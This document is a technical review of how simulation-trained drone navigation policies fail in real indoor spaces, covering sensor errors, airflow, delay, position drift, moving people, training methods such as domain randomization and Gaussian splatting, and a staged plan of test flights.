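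To check for this, the assessor can hang the room's thinnest objects in front of the stationary drone and move them back until they disappear from the reduced image that the policy receives. The distance at which they disappear has to be longer than the drone's stopping distance, vt + v²/(2a), where v is its speed, t the delay before it starts to brake and a its deceleration. At 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.15 seconds and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 metres to stop, so it could not stop in time for a cable that first appears in the image at 60 centimetres.

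### Camera and depth-sensor errors

Unlike a simulator, a real depth camera leaves systematic gaps in its distance readings. *Parkour in the Wild* (2025), a study of a legged robot, reports that the robot's stereo cameras lost data around the edges of objects, on some surfaces, along one side of the image and on anything too close, and that precision fell with distance. The gap at close range is especially awkward for a drone because an obstacle can vanish from the depth image just before the drone touches it.

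Studies disagree about how much harm comes from training on perfect distances. In *StereoEngine* (2026), a robot arm trained on them failed every task in reality. Adding 4 millimetres of random noise did not help, because the real errors depended on the material in view. *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* (2026) tested a drone planner on real recordings and found that training with simulated stereo errors, random noise or lower resolution brought no noticeable gain over exact distances. The difference in task probably explains much of the disagreement. An error of a few millimetres can make a gripper knock over a bottle instead of grasping its neck. A drone passing half a metre from a cupboard can tolerate an error of several centimetres, but not a failure to detect the cupboard at all.

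Filling in the missing readings reduced the gap for the drone planner, but it is risky near windows. If the glass returns no reading and the software fills the hole from distant readings around it, an unknown area appears clear. An assessor should ask whether the software treats missing readings as near, far or something in between.

*AirGym* (2025) takes the simpler precaution of capping every distance at 4.5 metres, both in training and in flight, which removes the least reliable readings. With this cap, the drone can see 3 seconds ahead at 1.5 metres per second, but would see less than 1 second ahead at 5 metres per second.

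Sensor errors can make a drone brake when nothing is in its way, or swerve repeatedly at the same cupboard. To find these errors, the assessor points the camera at each main surface from several measured distances, starting with the closest the drone will come, and records the depth error and the share of missing pixels. If the room gets direct sunlight, the assessor repeats the measurements in it, because sunlight can overwhelm the infrared pattern that many depth cameras project.

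### Moving air, payload and battery

Rotors push air downwards, and near a floor or wall some of it flows back around the drone. Simulators often leave out this airflow. When Sadeghi and Levine flew their drone below about 90 centimetres in a small maze of chairs and cardboard boards, the turbulence unsettled the drone and moved the boards. Air conditioning also created strong currents in their narrow corridors. If a drone wobbles or drifts at the same spot even when the room's appearance changes, the air is a likely cause.

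Payload and battery charge change how much the drone accelerates for a given command, so an extra camera or a weak battery can make it sink below its intended height. Low and colleagues' drone coped well with a 350-gram payload, 30% of its weight, and with air from a leaf blower. Their policy includes a small network that uses recent motion to estimate how strongly the drone is responding to thrust. Without this network, the drone completed three of five ordinary flights and stayed within 30 centimetres of the route for 38% of the distance instead of 96%, so their result is not evidence that other policies can carry extra weight. The air from the leaf blower also hit the drone only briefly, unlike a steady draught along a corridor.

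A policy can become less accurate when it is moved to a different drone. In *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real*, Molchanov, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a network that commands the motors directly, using measured position instead of images. They trained it for a 33-gram drone, which then followed a figure of eight with an average error of 19 centimetres. The same network had an error of 21 centimetres on a 73-gram drone and 47 centimetres on a 124-gram one, even after the team limited the largest drone's motor speed. All three drones flew stably, so a hover test would not have revealed the larger tracking errors.

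Hovering can still reveal a lot if someone measures it. The assessor weighs the drone fully equipped for flight, then has its conventional controller hold it at the planned height, first in mid-room and then near a wall, with the ventilation on. The assessor logs how far the drone drifts and how much throttle it needs, with a full battery and with a nearly empty one. The developer can also compare step responses, as *E2E-Fly* (2026) does, by giving the simulated and real drones the same sudden command and checking that their responses match in size and timing.

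### Delay and decision rate

By the time a command takes effect, the image it was based on is out of date. The camera, the network, the flight controller and the motors each add to the delay. Published delay figures often cover only the network, such as the 9 milliseconds in *From Field to Planning* (2026). In *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the full process from depth image to command ran 12 times a second, or once every 83 milliseconds.

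A drone with too much delay turns late, overshoots and overcorrects, so it swings from side to side, usually more at higher speeds. Molchanov and colleagues greatly reduced such oscillations by removing a software filter that delayed the gyroscope's readings. Ignoring the motors' delay during training mattered less. It made the drone overshoot more often but raised its average error only from 19 to 21 centimetres.

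A developer can measure a constant delay and include it in the simulator, as *Learning Event-based Obstacle Avoidance via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) did for its flight controller. Varying delays are harder to reproduce, and they caused the Illinois student team's crash in Abu Dhabi.

The whole delay is easy to measure on a bench. With the propellers off and the policy running, someone moves a board into the camera's view while a phone films the board and the motors in slow motion. The number of frames between the board appearing and the motors changing speed gives the delay. It makes sense to repeat the test many times once the computer is warm and use the longest delay in the stopping-distance formula.

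### Errors in estimated position

In training, the simulator supplies the drone's exact speed and the exact direction of the goal. In a real building, the drone has to estimate both, often using visual-inertial odometry, which tracks details in the camera image and combines them with measured accelerations. Small errors add up during the flight, so the drone may avoid every obstacle but still misjudge where the goal is and head for the wrong side of a wall.

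Many successful real flights avoid this problem by using motion capture. Zhang and colleagues' drone got its position from motion capture and a radio positioning system. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026), a drone using motion capture flew to 12 points around four cylinders, with gaps as narrow as 1 metre. It reached all 12, but on one leg it intruded 8 centimetres into an obstacle's boundary. A position error of 10 centimetres, larger than that intrusion, is possible in an ordinary building but not with motion capture.

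The way a study measures success can also hide position errors. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* counted a run as successful if the drone stopped within 1 metre of the goal according to the positioning device that the policy itself used. A drone that stopped 2 metres away could pass if the device wrongly placed it within 1 metre. Low and colleagues' test was closer to ordinary use because their policy received height, speed and orientation from onboard sensors and no sideways position, and they used motion capture only to measure the results.

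An assessor should ask how the drone got its position in the maker's tests. To measure drift in the position estimate in a particular building, someone can carry the drone from a mark on the floor, along the route and back, then compare the estimated end point with the mark. The error should be small compared with the drone's clearance in the narrowest gap.

### People as moving obstacles

People change direction without warning and react to the drone. Someone may step aside, freeze or reach out to grab it, and a child may run after it. A policy can't learn to allow for this if the simulator has no people in it, or if its people never behave this way.

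Researchers have often used objects in place of people. Sadeghi and Levine tested "dynamic obstacles" by suddenly placing a chair in the drone's path. The chair then stayed still, and the drone passed it on the left. The AirGym team threw balls and cubes at its drone at 10 to 15 metres per second. In more than 20 trials, the drone avoided them over 90% of the time. *OmniRisk* (2026) used a tennis ball, a foam basketball and a plush toy. Thrown objects like these move faster than people do indoors, but they follow a predictable path.

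Two recent projects flew drones near real pedestrians. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a depth camera in *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter*, and Xu and colleagues used lidar. Both simulators represented people as obstacles moving in straight lines at 1 to 5 metres per second.

Mei and colleagues trained their network to predict the risk of a collision from the last 15 depth images. During training, the simulator calculated the correct risk from each obstacle's position p and velocity v, both relative to the drone. If neither changes speed or direction, they are closest after t = −(p·v)/|v|² seconds, when the gap is |p + tv|. The risk is higher when the gap is small and the time is short.

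The formula's weakness is that it assumes neither the drone nor the person will change course. Suppose a drone flies forward at 2 metres per second while a person stands 3 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left. The formula predicts that they will be closest in 1.5 seconds, 1 metre apart. Half a second after that prediction, the person steps towards the drone's path at 1 metre per second. The predicted gap is now zero, and the drone has one second to react.

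In the real tests, Mei and colleagues' drone braked to a hover when a pedestrian came out from behind cover, then flew around them. Xu and colleagues asked several people to walk about erratically, and the drone slowed, stopped or backed away. Neither paper gives the number of flights with people or of failures, so the tests show that the drones can avoid people but not how reliably. The walkers were also taking part in an experiment, and a visitor who doesn't expect a drone may behave differently.

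The simulated results are less reassuring. Mei and colleagues' policy succeeded in 95% of 20 runs with 10 fixed and 10 moving obstacles, but in only 55% with 25 of each. Xu and colleagues' success rate among 33 moving obstacles fell from 90% to 60% when the obstacles' speed limit rose from 1 to 3 metres per second. These spaces were more crowded than most rooms, but the failures Xu and colleagues describe could easily occur indoors. Their drone hit fast obstacles that emerged from behind others, and obstacles that abruptly changed their motion. Mei and colleagues add that their forward-facing camera leaves blind spots, so someone could approach from the side unseen.

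In a test by Low and colleagues, four people moved through the camera's view while the drone followed its fixed route. All five flights succeeded, which shows that movement in the picture did not distract the policy. But the flights do not show that the drone would have avoided someone standing in its way, because the policy had only learned to follow the route.

*HumanFlow* (Schaefer, Näf and Leutenegger, 2026) uses more realistic human motion. Its system predicts how a partly hidden person will move, and in simulation it avoided collisions with people whose movements came from recordings. The paper notes that earlier drone studies typically assumed stationary people, perfect observations or a static environment. However, the recorded people do not react to the drone, and the team has not reported real flights.

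An assessor should ask the maker whether training represented people as moving columns, as recorded human motion, or not at all. The assessor can then move a soft, person-sized dummy on a trolley into the drone's path from a doorway, from the side and from behind, at standing, seated and child height. People should stay out of the room until the drone reliably stops for the dummy.

### How small errors compound

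Any of these differences can cause a crash, even if it is small. As with a policy trained only to copy an expert, one small error can bring the drone to a less familiar view, which can then lead to a larger error.

Suppose a drone 50 centimetres wide flies down the middle of a corridor 2 metres wide with a heading error of 3 degrees. After 5 metres, it is 26 centimetres off centre. Its policy was trained on fewer views from off centre, so suppose the error doubles to 6 degrees. Over the next 5 metres, the drone would drift another 53 centimetres, which is enough for it to touch the wall.

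Low and colleagues saw this kind of loop in a version of their policy that relied directly on its own estimate of how the drone responds to thrust. Poor estimates made the drone fly badly, which made the next estimates worse. Although this version had learned from the same data as the standard one, its estimate varied about four times as much, and only one flight in five went as planned, compared with five in five for the standard version.

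Different kinds of error can also make each other worse. Dim light can degrade both the position estimate and the policy's view, and a late correction has to be sharper, which tilts the camera further. A drone can therefore pass each check separately and still fly unsafely.

A good test of recovery is to start the drone slightly off its route, or turned 20 degrees away from it, and see whether it returns. Low and colleagues prepared their policy for this by starting many simulated flights away from the intended path. After a crash, the most useful part of the log is the first departure from normal flight, which may come several seconds before the impact. The last few images are less useful because they nearly always look unfamiliar, whatever the original cause.

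### Locating the gap in flight logs

Logs can reveal a difference that nobody thought to check. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2024), in *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection*, studied an eight-rotor outdoor drone weighing about 10 kilograms. Its learned controller used no images and countered the wind by adjusting the drone's commanded velocity by up to 1 metre per second in each horizontal direction. The drone is very different from a small indoor one, but the method works for both.

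The team made five real flights, estimating the wind by letting the drone drift, then repeated the flights in the simulator with the estimated wind. On the four shorter flights, the real drone strayed 1.18 metres from its intended line on average, compared with 0.49 metres in simulation. On the longer flight, the figures were 1.29 and 0.54 metres. The comparison did not identify why the real drone strayed further.

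Next, they compared the real and simulated distributions of each logged quantity using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two distributions are the same and about 0.69 if they do not overlap. Horizontal position and speed matched well, but heading did not. The simulated drone had always faced the same way, while the real autopilot turned the drone towards each new waypoint.

To find where on the route this mattered, the team trained a network to compress 12 simulated measurements into six numbers and then reconstruct the measurements. Such a network makes larger errors on data unlike its training data. On a map of the real flights, the errors were largest where the drone flew south, facing the opposite way from the simulated drone. When the team left out the heading data, the errors became much smaller.

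Heading was therefore the biggest difference in the logs, but it may not have caused the extra deviation. The drone did not go much further off course when flying south, and the real autopilot's software also differed from the simulated controller. The team would have had to fix the heading and fly again to find out. They considered the deviation acceptable for many outdoor uses because the drone stayed within 5 metres of its line, but in a hallway 2 metres wide, an average deviation of 1.2 metres would put the drone into the wall.

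To use this method on a visual policy, the developer needs a log of the images exactly as the policy received them, along with every command, the estimated speed and position, and the battery voltage, all timed by the same clock. The images are essential because, until impact, the motion data from a flight into a glass door can look the same as that from a flight through an open door.

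## Choosing a training method and checking what it leaves uncovered

A developer can narrow the sim-to-real gap by varying the simulator widely, copying a real room into it, simplifying the policy's input, discouraging risky flying or adding some real data. Each method deals with only some of the differences between the simulator and the real room. An assessor usually receives a finished policy and can't change its training, but if they know which method was used, they can concentrate the tests on the differences it doesn't cover.

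### Varying the simulator

Domain randomization means varying the simulator so widely that the policy cannot rely on any one setting. If every wall in training is white, a network can learn to recognise walls by that colour and then fail in a room with green walls. Changing the walls' colour and material from one image to the next makes colour useless for recognising them, so the network has to use more dependable cues, such as the line where the floor meets the wall.

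For CAD2RL, Sadeghi and Levine built 12 simulated hallways by hand, trained on nine and kept three for testing. They randomly chose the wall textures, such as wood, metal, carpet and stone, and the position and direction of the lights. They also varied the furniture and the camera's height and angle. Many of the images looked unlike any real building, but they reasoned that a wide enough range would include the properties of real hallways.

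Developers can also vary the physics. *ClearNav* (Azad, Huang and Li, 2026) varies gravity slightly between simulated flights. This stands in for errors in the drone's assumed weight and thrust.

Sadeghi and Levine trained the same network on four image sets of equal size to find out which worked best. One set showed their nine hallways with random textures and lighting. Two used fixed textures and lighting, one with three hallways and the other with all nine. The last came from the realistic 3D scan of a Cory Hall hallway.

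They tested each network on 620 photographs from five real hallways in Cory Hall and Sutardja Dai Hall. The network classified each pixel by whether it showed an obstacle within a set distance, which the pair varied from 1 to 4 metres. A depth camera provided the correct labels. The pair measured precision, the share of pixels labelled free that really were free, and recall, the share of truly free pixels that the network labelled free. Low precision is more dangerous than low recall because the drone would treat obstacles as open space.

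The network trained on randomized hallways did best. It beat the one trained on the realistic scan by a substantial margin, even though the scan showed a hallway much like those in the photographs. The strongest evidence for randomization is the comparison with a network trained on the same nine hallways with fixed textures and lighting, because nothing else differed. The scan came from only one building, so that network's poor result may be due to a lack of variety rather than to realism.

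This comparison tested whether a network could find open space in a still picture. No drone flew, so it provides no evidence about delay, drift or moving air. It is also a weak test of how well the network handles glass, because depth cameras often misread glass and some of the "correct" answers for it may have been wrong.

Randomization prepares a policy only for what the developer varied, and CAD2RL did not vary reflections. The developer also has to choose the ranges by hand, and Zhang and colleagues warn that adapting to unrealistic variations tends to make policies overcautious. An assessor should ask for a list of everything the developer varied, with the ranges, and then check where the drone will fly for anything the list doesn't cover, such as a mirrored wall or an unusually narrow corridor.

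### Rebuilding a real room

In GaussFly, Zhang and colleagues instead made the simulator look like a real room. They filmed two rooms with a phone for four to five minutes each, and each obstacle for about a minute. Software worked out the phone's position for every frame, then applied Gaussian splatting, which adjusts coloured blobs until the pictures rendered from them match the film. The team modelled the obstacles separately from the rooms so they could rearrange them between simulated flights.

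To render a pixel, the program combines the blobs in front of it, from nearest to farthest. If blob i has colour cᵢ and opacity αᵢ, from 0 for invisible to 1 for solid, the pixel's colour is:

C = Σ cᵢ αᵢ (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁)

If the nearest blob has an opacity of 0.6, it supplies 60% of the colour. If the next has an opacity of 0.5, it supplies half of the remaining 40%, or 20%.

Different arrangements of blobs can produce nearly the same picture, so a wall can look right and still be slightly out of place. Zhang and colleagues therefore added geometric rules that made the blobs lie flat along surfaces, and built a solid model of the room from the blobs to detect collisions. Without the geometric rules, the policy collided more often in simulation. An assessor should ask how the developer checked the distances in a rebuilt room.

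The team also trained an image encoder, the part of a network that condenses a picture into a short list of numbers. They used 10,000 rendered images and a method called contrastive learning. The training program makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping or blurring it, and teaches the encoder to give both copies similar numbers and other images different ones. For copies i and j, training reduces this quantity:

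L = −log [exp(s(i,j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i,k)/τ)]

Here s is the similarity between two lists of numbers, where 1 is a perfect match, and the sum runs over a batch of images. The team set τ to 0.07, so a similarity of 0.9 counts about 17 times as much as one of 0.7. The encoder therefore has to ignore whatever the alterations change. One alteration was mirroring, which is an odd choice for a drone because an encoder that ignores mirroring is less likely to record which side an obstacle is on.

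The team then froze the encoder's weights and trained the policy by reinforcement learning in the first room. In real flights, the policy succeeded 80% of the time in that room and 65% in the second. With only 20 flights in each room, the true rate in the second could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 85%. The team did not report how many of the failures were collisions. Although the policy had never flown in the second room, the room may not have been entirely new to the encoder, because the encoder's images came from "the reconstructed environments" and the team had reconstructed both rooms.

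These results are consistent with CAD2RL, in which Sadeghi and Levine compared varied images with realistic ones from a single building. Zhang and colleagues added variety to realistic scenes by moving the obstacles and goals between flights and changing the brightness and colour of the images. They did not train a second policy in varied but unrealistic rooms, so their flights cannot show which approach works better. Neither study gives a developer reason to choose realism instead of variety.

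The main weakness of a rebuilt room is its lighting. The blobs store the room's light and shadows as they were during filming. The simulator can brighten or tint the whole picture, but it can't move a shadow or add glare from a low sun. The copy also goes out of date when someone rearranges the room, which is the kind of change that most disrupted Low and colleagues' policy.

Gaussian splatting therefore suits a drone that will always fly in one room, provided the developer films that room and varies the digital copy. It is less practical for a drone that must enter many rooms. Shen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stereo-Planner* that building a varied training set this way takes a lot of work, because each scene must be filmed and rebuilt.

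### Using depth instead of colour

A developer can also remove from the images the details that differ most between simulation and reality. In a depth image, each pixel holds a distance, so a red wall and a white wall 2 metres away look the same. *Learning Agile, Vision-based Drone Flight* (2023) describes a simulation-trained drone that used depth images to fly at 10 metres per second through forests and collapsed buildings. The developers added realistic sensor errors to the simulated images.

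Calculating those errors during training is slow. Yu, De Wagter and de Croon (2025), in *Depth Transfer*, trained their policy on exact distances and dealt with the real camera's errors afterwards. Their method has three main steps:

1. They trained an encoder to reduce each simulated depth image to 64 numbers, from which another network could rebuild the image.
2. They trained the policy in simulation on these numbers, combined with a memory of earlier images and the drone's own motion.
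3. They collected about 6,000 images from a real depth camera and continued training the encoder, but not the policy. Meanwhile, another network, the discriminator, learned to tell from the 64 numbers whether an image was real or simulated. The training program adjusted the encoder to make this harder.

If the alignment works, a real obstacle produces numbers similar to a simulated one's, and the policy can respond as it did in training. Training on exact distances took 18 hours, compared with about 50 when the simulator calculated realistic stereo depth throughout.

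In simulation, when the team switched from exact to stereo depth, alignment nearly doubled the success rate. In a real forest, the drone swerved erratically and collided twice without alignment, but with it the drone avoided the obstacles and reached its target. Alignment also reduced a score of how separable the real and simulated images were after encoding from 0.97 to 0.86, where lower is better. Aligning the encoder to images from a more realistic simulator reduced the score only to 0.93, which suggests that the real images were worth collecting.

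The team replaced each pixel with the nearest distance in the small patch around it, so that thin objects such as branches looked thicker. Most of the remaining failures involved very small branches or large errors in the drone's estimated position.

Alignment can't restore information that the camera never recorded. If the camera measures the distance to the wall behind a window instead of to the glass, the encoder receives an image of open space. The discriminator also compares collections of images rather than matched pairs, so the collections can look alike even if the encoder misrepresents one rare surface. An assessor should ask where the real images came from and whether they included glass, glossy floors and direct sunlight. The complete system is not strictly simulation-trained, because those real images helped set the encoder's weights.

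Depth data can also leave out too much detail. In *GRaD-Nav* (2025), a drone had to find and fly through a gate in different surroundings, and the missing detail seriously reduced its success rate in real flights when it used only depth data.

### Starting from a pretrained encoder

Some developers keep colour images and use an encoder already trained on a large, varied set of images. Suomela and colleagues chose a small encoder trained to imitate several larger vision models, including models that estimate depth and outline objects. They froze its weights so that training on simulated images could not distort what it had learned.

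This made their wheeled robot much less sensitive to lighting. The team photographed one easy route in ordinary indoor light (220 lux) and again in dim light (25 lux), then ran the robot at light levels between the two. Their policy succeeded every time with both sets of photographs. An earlier system, ViNT, worked when the light was close to that in the photographs but failed as the difference grew.

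The task an encoder was originally trained on matters, as well as the number of pictures it was trained with. Suomela and colleagues' robot failed most of its real runs with an encoder trained only to classify pictures. Zhang and colleagues also found that a classification encoder worked worse than their own. An encoder can name the main object in a photograph without recording how far away it is.

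Shen and colleagues tested this in simulation with a drone that has two colour cameras. They trained it among random obstacles with little texture, then tested it in a forest and an industrial site that it had not trained in. It attempted 100 routes in each at 8 metres per second.

| Encoder | Success in forest | Success in industrial site |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained to recover 3D shape | 95% | 95% |
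| Pretrained for general image tasks | 5% | 62% |
| No pretraining | 2% | 27% |

The general encoder responded mainly to textures and object types, while the 3D encoder responded more to shape, which differs less between simulated and real scenes. The team also flew a real drone at nearly 8 metres per second without further training. That is far faster than most rooms allow, so the results are better evidence about handling the change in appearance from simulation to reality than about flying close to furniture.

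A pretrained encoder does not correct errors in the simulated physics or delay. It also makes the policy's limits harder to list. A developer who randomized a simulator knows the ranges they used, but may not know which lighting conditions or surfaces were missing from the images someone else used to train the encoder. The assessor has to find those gaps by testing, and should repeat the tests if the encoder changes, even if the new version scores the same in simulation.

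### Making safety part of the training

The methods above help a policy interpret its sensor data. A developer can also change the training reward so that the drone slows down or keeps its distance. Several recent projects do this with a differentiable simulator.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has to use scores to estimate which changes to the policy would help. A differentiable simulator allows this to be calculated directly, because it computes each step of the flight with a formula whose slope is known. Suppose a drone accelerates sideways at a metres per second squared for t seconds to avoid a pole. It moves ½at² metres, so each extra 0.1 metres per second squared adds 5 centimetres of clearance over 1 second. The training program can also calculate how each weight in the network affects a. Multiplying the two slopes gives the effect of that weight on the clearance. The program repeats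 this backwards through every step of the flight and then adjusts all the weights together.

The slopes are only as accurate as the formulas used to compute them. Azad and colleagues model the drone as a single point and calculate its tilt from the commanded thrust, which can be inaccurate when the drone turns sharply. The slopes can also become extremely large over hundreds of steps, so the team shrinks them as they pass backwards through the steps.

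**Penalties.** A penalty adds a cost for unsafe behaviour to the total that training tries to reduce. Azad and colleagues began with an existing policy whose training penalized flying towards the nearest obstacle, but not flying fast alongside it. They added penalties for flying fast near obstacles, for flying sideways and for not turning the camera towards the route ahead. The speed penalty is:

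|v| exp(−2 max(0, d − δ))

Here |v| is the drone's speed, d is its clearance from the nearest obstacle and δ is a safety margin. Inside the margin, the penalty equals the speed. It falls to 37% of the speed half a metre beyond the margin, and to 2% at 2 metres beyond.

The team compared the new policy, ClearNav, with the original in 18 simulated scenarios that neither had trained in, flying each policy 128 times per scenario. ClearNav reached the goal in 97.1% of flights and the original in 90.3%. Collisions fell from 8.2% to 2.9%. But in scenes like those used for training, adding the speed penalty made no measurable difference, because both versions already succeeded about 99% of the time.

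ClearNav had also trained at a wider range of speeds, which could explain some of the improvement. The team therefore tested the speed penalty alone in four scenarios, giving both policies the same commanded speeds. Collisions still fell from 8.4% to 2.6%, so the penalty probably caused much of the improvement.

A drone that collides less often can still do as much harm if it flies faster. ClearNav averaged 3.39 metres per second, compared with 2.24 for the original, so a collision at its average speed would have 2.3 times the energy. In the scenario with the most tightly clustered obstacles, ClearNav also collided slightly more often, in 10.9% of flights compared with 8.6%. An assessor should ask for the speed at impact as well as the number of collisions.

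Several hazards remain:

- **Moving people.** Neither policy met a moving obstacle in training. In 11 simulated scenarios with moving obstacles, ClearNav succeeded in 73.9% of flights and the original in 64.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.
- **Obstacles outside the camera's view.** The training penalties used exact distances in every direction, but the drone's camera covers only 89 degrees.
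- **Glass.** The software treats missing depth readings as distant free space, which is risky near windows.

The real flights took place on one course with four obstacles. ClearNav reached the goal, while the original policy hit the surrounding net. Azad and colleagues do not give the number of flights, so the result is a demonstration and does not establish a success rate.

**Constraints.** The developer has to choose the weight of each penalty. If it is too low, a policy can score well by cutting corners, and if it is too high, the drone may stay safe by never reaching its goal. With a constraint, the developer sets a limit on the safety cost and the training program adjusts the weight. If J is the cost of flying slowly or roughly, C the safety cost, λ the weight and α the limit, the two methods are:

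- Penalty: minimize J + λC, with λ fixed.
- Constraint: minimize J while keeping C ≤ α.

To enforce the constraint, the program adds η(C − α) to λ after each training step, where C is the safety cost, and never lets λ fall below zero. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, from October 2026, uses η = 0.05 and α = 0.35, so a safety cost of 0.75 raises λ by 0.02 and a cost of 0.15 lowers it by 0.01.

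The team designed the safety cost to emphasize the worst moment of a flight. If one step out of 300 has a cost of 2, roughly the maximum, and the others have a cost of 0, the average is 0.007. That is well below the limit, even though the drone has gone deep into an obstacle. The team instead averages exp(20c), where c is the cost of each step, then takes the logarithm and divides by 20. This gives 1.71, far above the limit.

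The team compared several training methods in 10,240 simulated flights around four cylinders. In this simulator, a drone could pass through an obstacle and still reach its goal.

| Training method | Reached the goal | Entered an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 4 | 100% | 99.2% |
| Fixed weight of 16 | 67.9% | 8.7% |
| Fixed weight of 32 | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Constraint | 100% | 0.4% |
| Earlier method with a different penalty | 100% | 0% |

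The constraint avoided the poor trade-offs of the three fixed weights, but the earlier penalty method was even safer and stayed much further from the obstacles. The constraint did better than the earlier method in rooms with eight obstacles and narrower gaps, reaching the goal in 99.0% of flights compared with 58.3%. However, about one in 20 of its flights in those rooms went at least 19 centimetres into an obstacle.

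A policy trained with a safety limit can still exceed it in flight. In the four-cylinder test, the average safety cost was 0.57, above the limit of 0.35, which corresponds to a clearance of roughly 26 centimetres. The team measured clearance from the drone's centre, which came within 2 centimetres of an obstacle or entered it in about one flight in 20. In those flights, the frame or rotors of a real drone would have hit the obstacle. The team suggests enlarging the obstacles in the policy's input to create a margin.

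When the team moved the policy to a simulator with more realistic physics, the average deepest intrusion over 100 flights rose from 0.1 to 19 millimetres, and the worst was 97 millimetres. The 8-centimetre intrusion in the real flights happened even though the team used motion capture and supplied the position and radius of every obstacle. The policy was therefore not a visual one. With a visual policy, a clearance constraint cannot protect a person whom the camera fails to detect.

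### Adding real flights

In *Generalization through Simulation*, Kang, Belkhale and colleagues (2019) used a simulator to teach a network to interpret images, and used real flights to teach it how the drone moves. They flew a 27-gram Crazyflie with a small added camera. The drone stayed 40 centimetres above the floor and moved at 0.3 metres per second, and the network controlled only its turning.

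The team first trained a network by reinforcement learning on 17 million samples from 3D scans of buildings. They then used it to fly the real drone in one hallway for an hour, collecting 14,000 samples. Next, they copied its image-processing layers into a new network, froze them and trained the remaining layers on the real data. The new network predicts whether a planned series of turns will lead to a collision within 3 seconds. In flight, the software compares many possible series of turns, makes the first turn of the best one and then plans again.

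The team flew each version five times in a straight hallway that was not in the real data. The hybrid flew for a median of 85.8 seconds before a collision, out of a maximum of 86, compared with 16.5 seconds for the simulation-only policy and 7.8 seconds for a network trained only on the real data.

Adding real data did not always help. When the team continued training the whole simulation-trained network on the real samples, its median fell from 16.5 to 6.0 seconds. The network probably overfitted, meaning it learned peculiarities of a small data set instead of general rules. An assessor should therefore ask for results from before and after the training on real data, measured in a room that supplied none of the data.

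The hybrid also completed 60% to 80% of its attempts in harder tests with a tilted camera, a curved hallway and a zigzag hallway, while the simulation-only policy completed none. These percentages are rough because each test had five attempts. Some flights in the curved hallway ended at a glass door. The real data contained no glass doors, and the drone could fly through many of the glass doors in the simulator, so training may have taught the network that such doors were open.

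A developer who trains a policy on real flights has to accept real crashes. If the drone crashed as often during data collection as the simulation-only policy did in the test hallway, the hour of flying included about 200 collisions. That may be acceptable for a 30-gram drone in an empty corridor, but not for a 1-kilogram drone or in an occupied room. The data also come from one drone in one place. A heavier battery or different propellers could make the data out of date, and the developer would then have to collect new flight data instead of changing a number in the simulator.

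Real flights are most useful when the remaining problem is how the drone moves, such as drift or air currents. If the problem is how the scene looks to the camera, a developer can first try a simulator with more varied scenes, a better encoder or extra camera images, without crashing a drone to collect data.

### Comparing the methods

Developers often combine these methods, as Zhang and colleagues did with splatting and randomization. The combined methods can still all leave the same hazard uncovered, so the assessor should check the last column for every method the maker used.

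| Method | Hazards it can reduce | Hazards it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Unfamiliar colours, textures, lighting and layouts; errors in weight or thrust, if the developer varies the physics | Anything the developer did not vary, often including reflections and people's movements |
| Gaussian splatting | Differences between the simulator and the appearance of a filmed room | New shadows or glare, rearranged furniture, errors in the rebuilt distances, rooms nobody filmed |
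| Depth images | Changes in colour and decoration | Glass, missing readings, lost visual detail |
| Depth alignment | Typical errors of a real depth camera | Glass that looks like open space, very thin objects, errors in estimated position |
| Pretrained image encoder | Changes in lighting and appearance | Delay, incorrect physics, unknown gaps in the original picture collection |
| Safety penalties | High speed near obstacles, movement outside the camera's view | Obstacles the sensors miss, people who move unpredictably, harder impacts if the drone flies faster |
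| Safety constraint | A poorly chosen balance between clearance and progress | Undetected obstacles, errors in estimated position, clearances below the limit outside training |
| Some real flight data | Drift, air currents and other errors in simulated motion | Surfaces and situations missing from the data, changes to the drone, crashes during data collection |

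## Running test flights and working out what they prove

Knowing how a developer trained a policy helps an assessor guess where it will fail, but estimating how often it will fail takes test flights. These flights have to start before anyone knows whether the drone is safe. An assessor can limit the risk by testing in stages, so that a crash does no harm in the early stages and people come near the drone only in the last one.

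### Five stages of testing

| Stage | What happens | What the drone must do to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out simulated rooms | The policy flies in thousands of rooms that the developer kept out of training | Stay below the agreed failure rate, with an explanation for each kind of crash |
| A second, more faithful simulator | The policy flies with realistic images, sensor errors and delays, under several kinds of lighting and decoration | Do about as well as before, with no new kind of crash |
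| Netted area | The real drone flies among soft obstacles, with nobody inside the net | Obey the stop button every time, match the simulated stopping distance and complete a preset number of flights without contact |
| Empty real rooms | The drone flies in several rooms like those where it will work, at different times of day, with a dummy in its path | Complete a larger preset number of flights without contact, always keeping a minimum clearance |
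| Rooms with people behind a barrier | People walk, sit and reach out on the far side of a net | Never touch the net, and slow down or turn away when someone approaches |

These pass marks are a suggested starting point. The failure limit and the number of flights should depend on how badly the drone could hurt someone. The assessor should write both down before testing starts, because it is tempting to relax a limit the drone has just missed.

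Testing in a second simulator can show whether a policy has learned the peculiarities of the first. This works best if the two simulators use different software to draw the images and calculate the motion. After a crash in one of the real-world flight stages, the developer should find the cause, reproduce it in simulation if possible, and take the corrected version through the earlier stages again.

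Within each real-world stage, it helps to add difficulty gradually. In *Learning-Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance for a UAV Using Only Three Range Sensors* (2026), a Crazyflie flew first in an empty space, then with one fixed obstacle, then with four, and finally with one moving obstacle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Autonomous Decision-Making for Cooperative UAVs* (2025) shows why the later steps matter. A lidar-equipped drone flew past a single cardboard obstacle and back without trouble, but among several it came too close and clipped them because its guidance did not account for momentum. The cardboard limited the damage. The team then added an override that pushed the drone away from anything within 60 centimetres.

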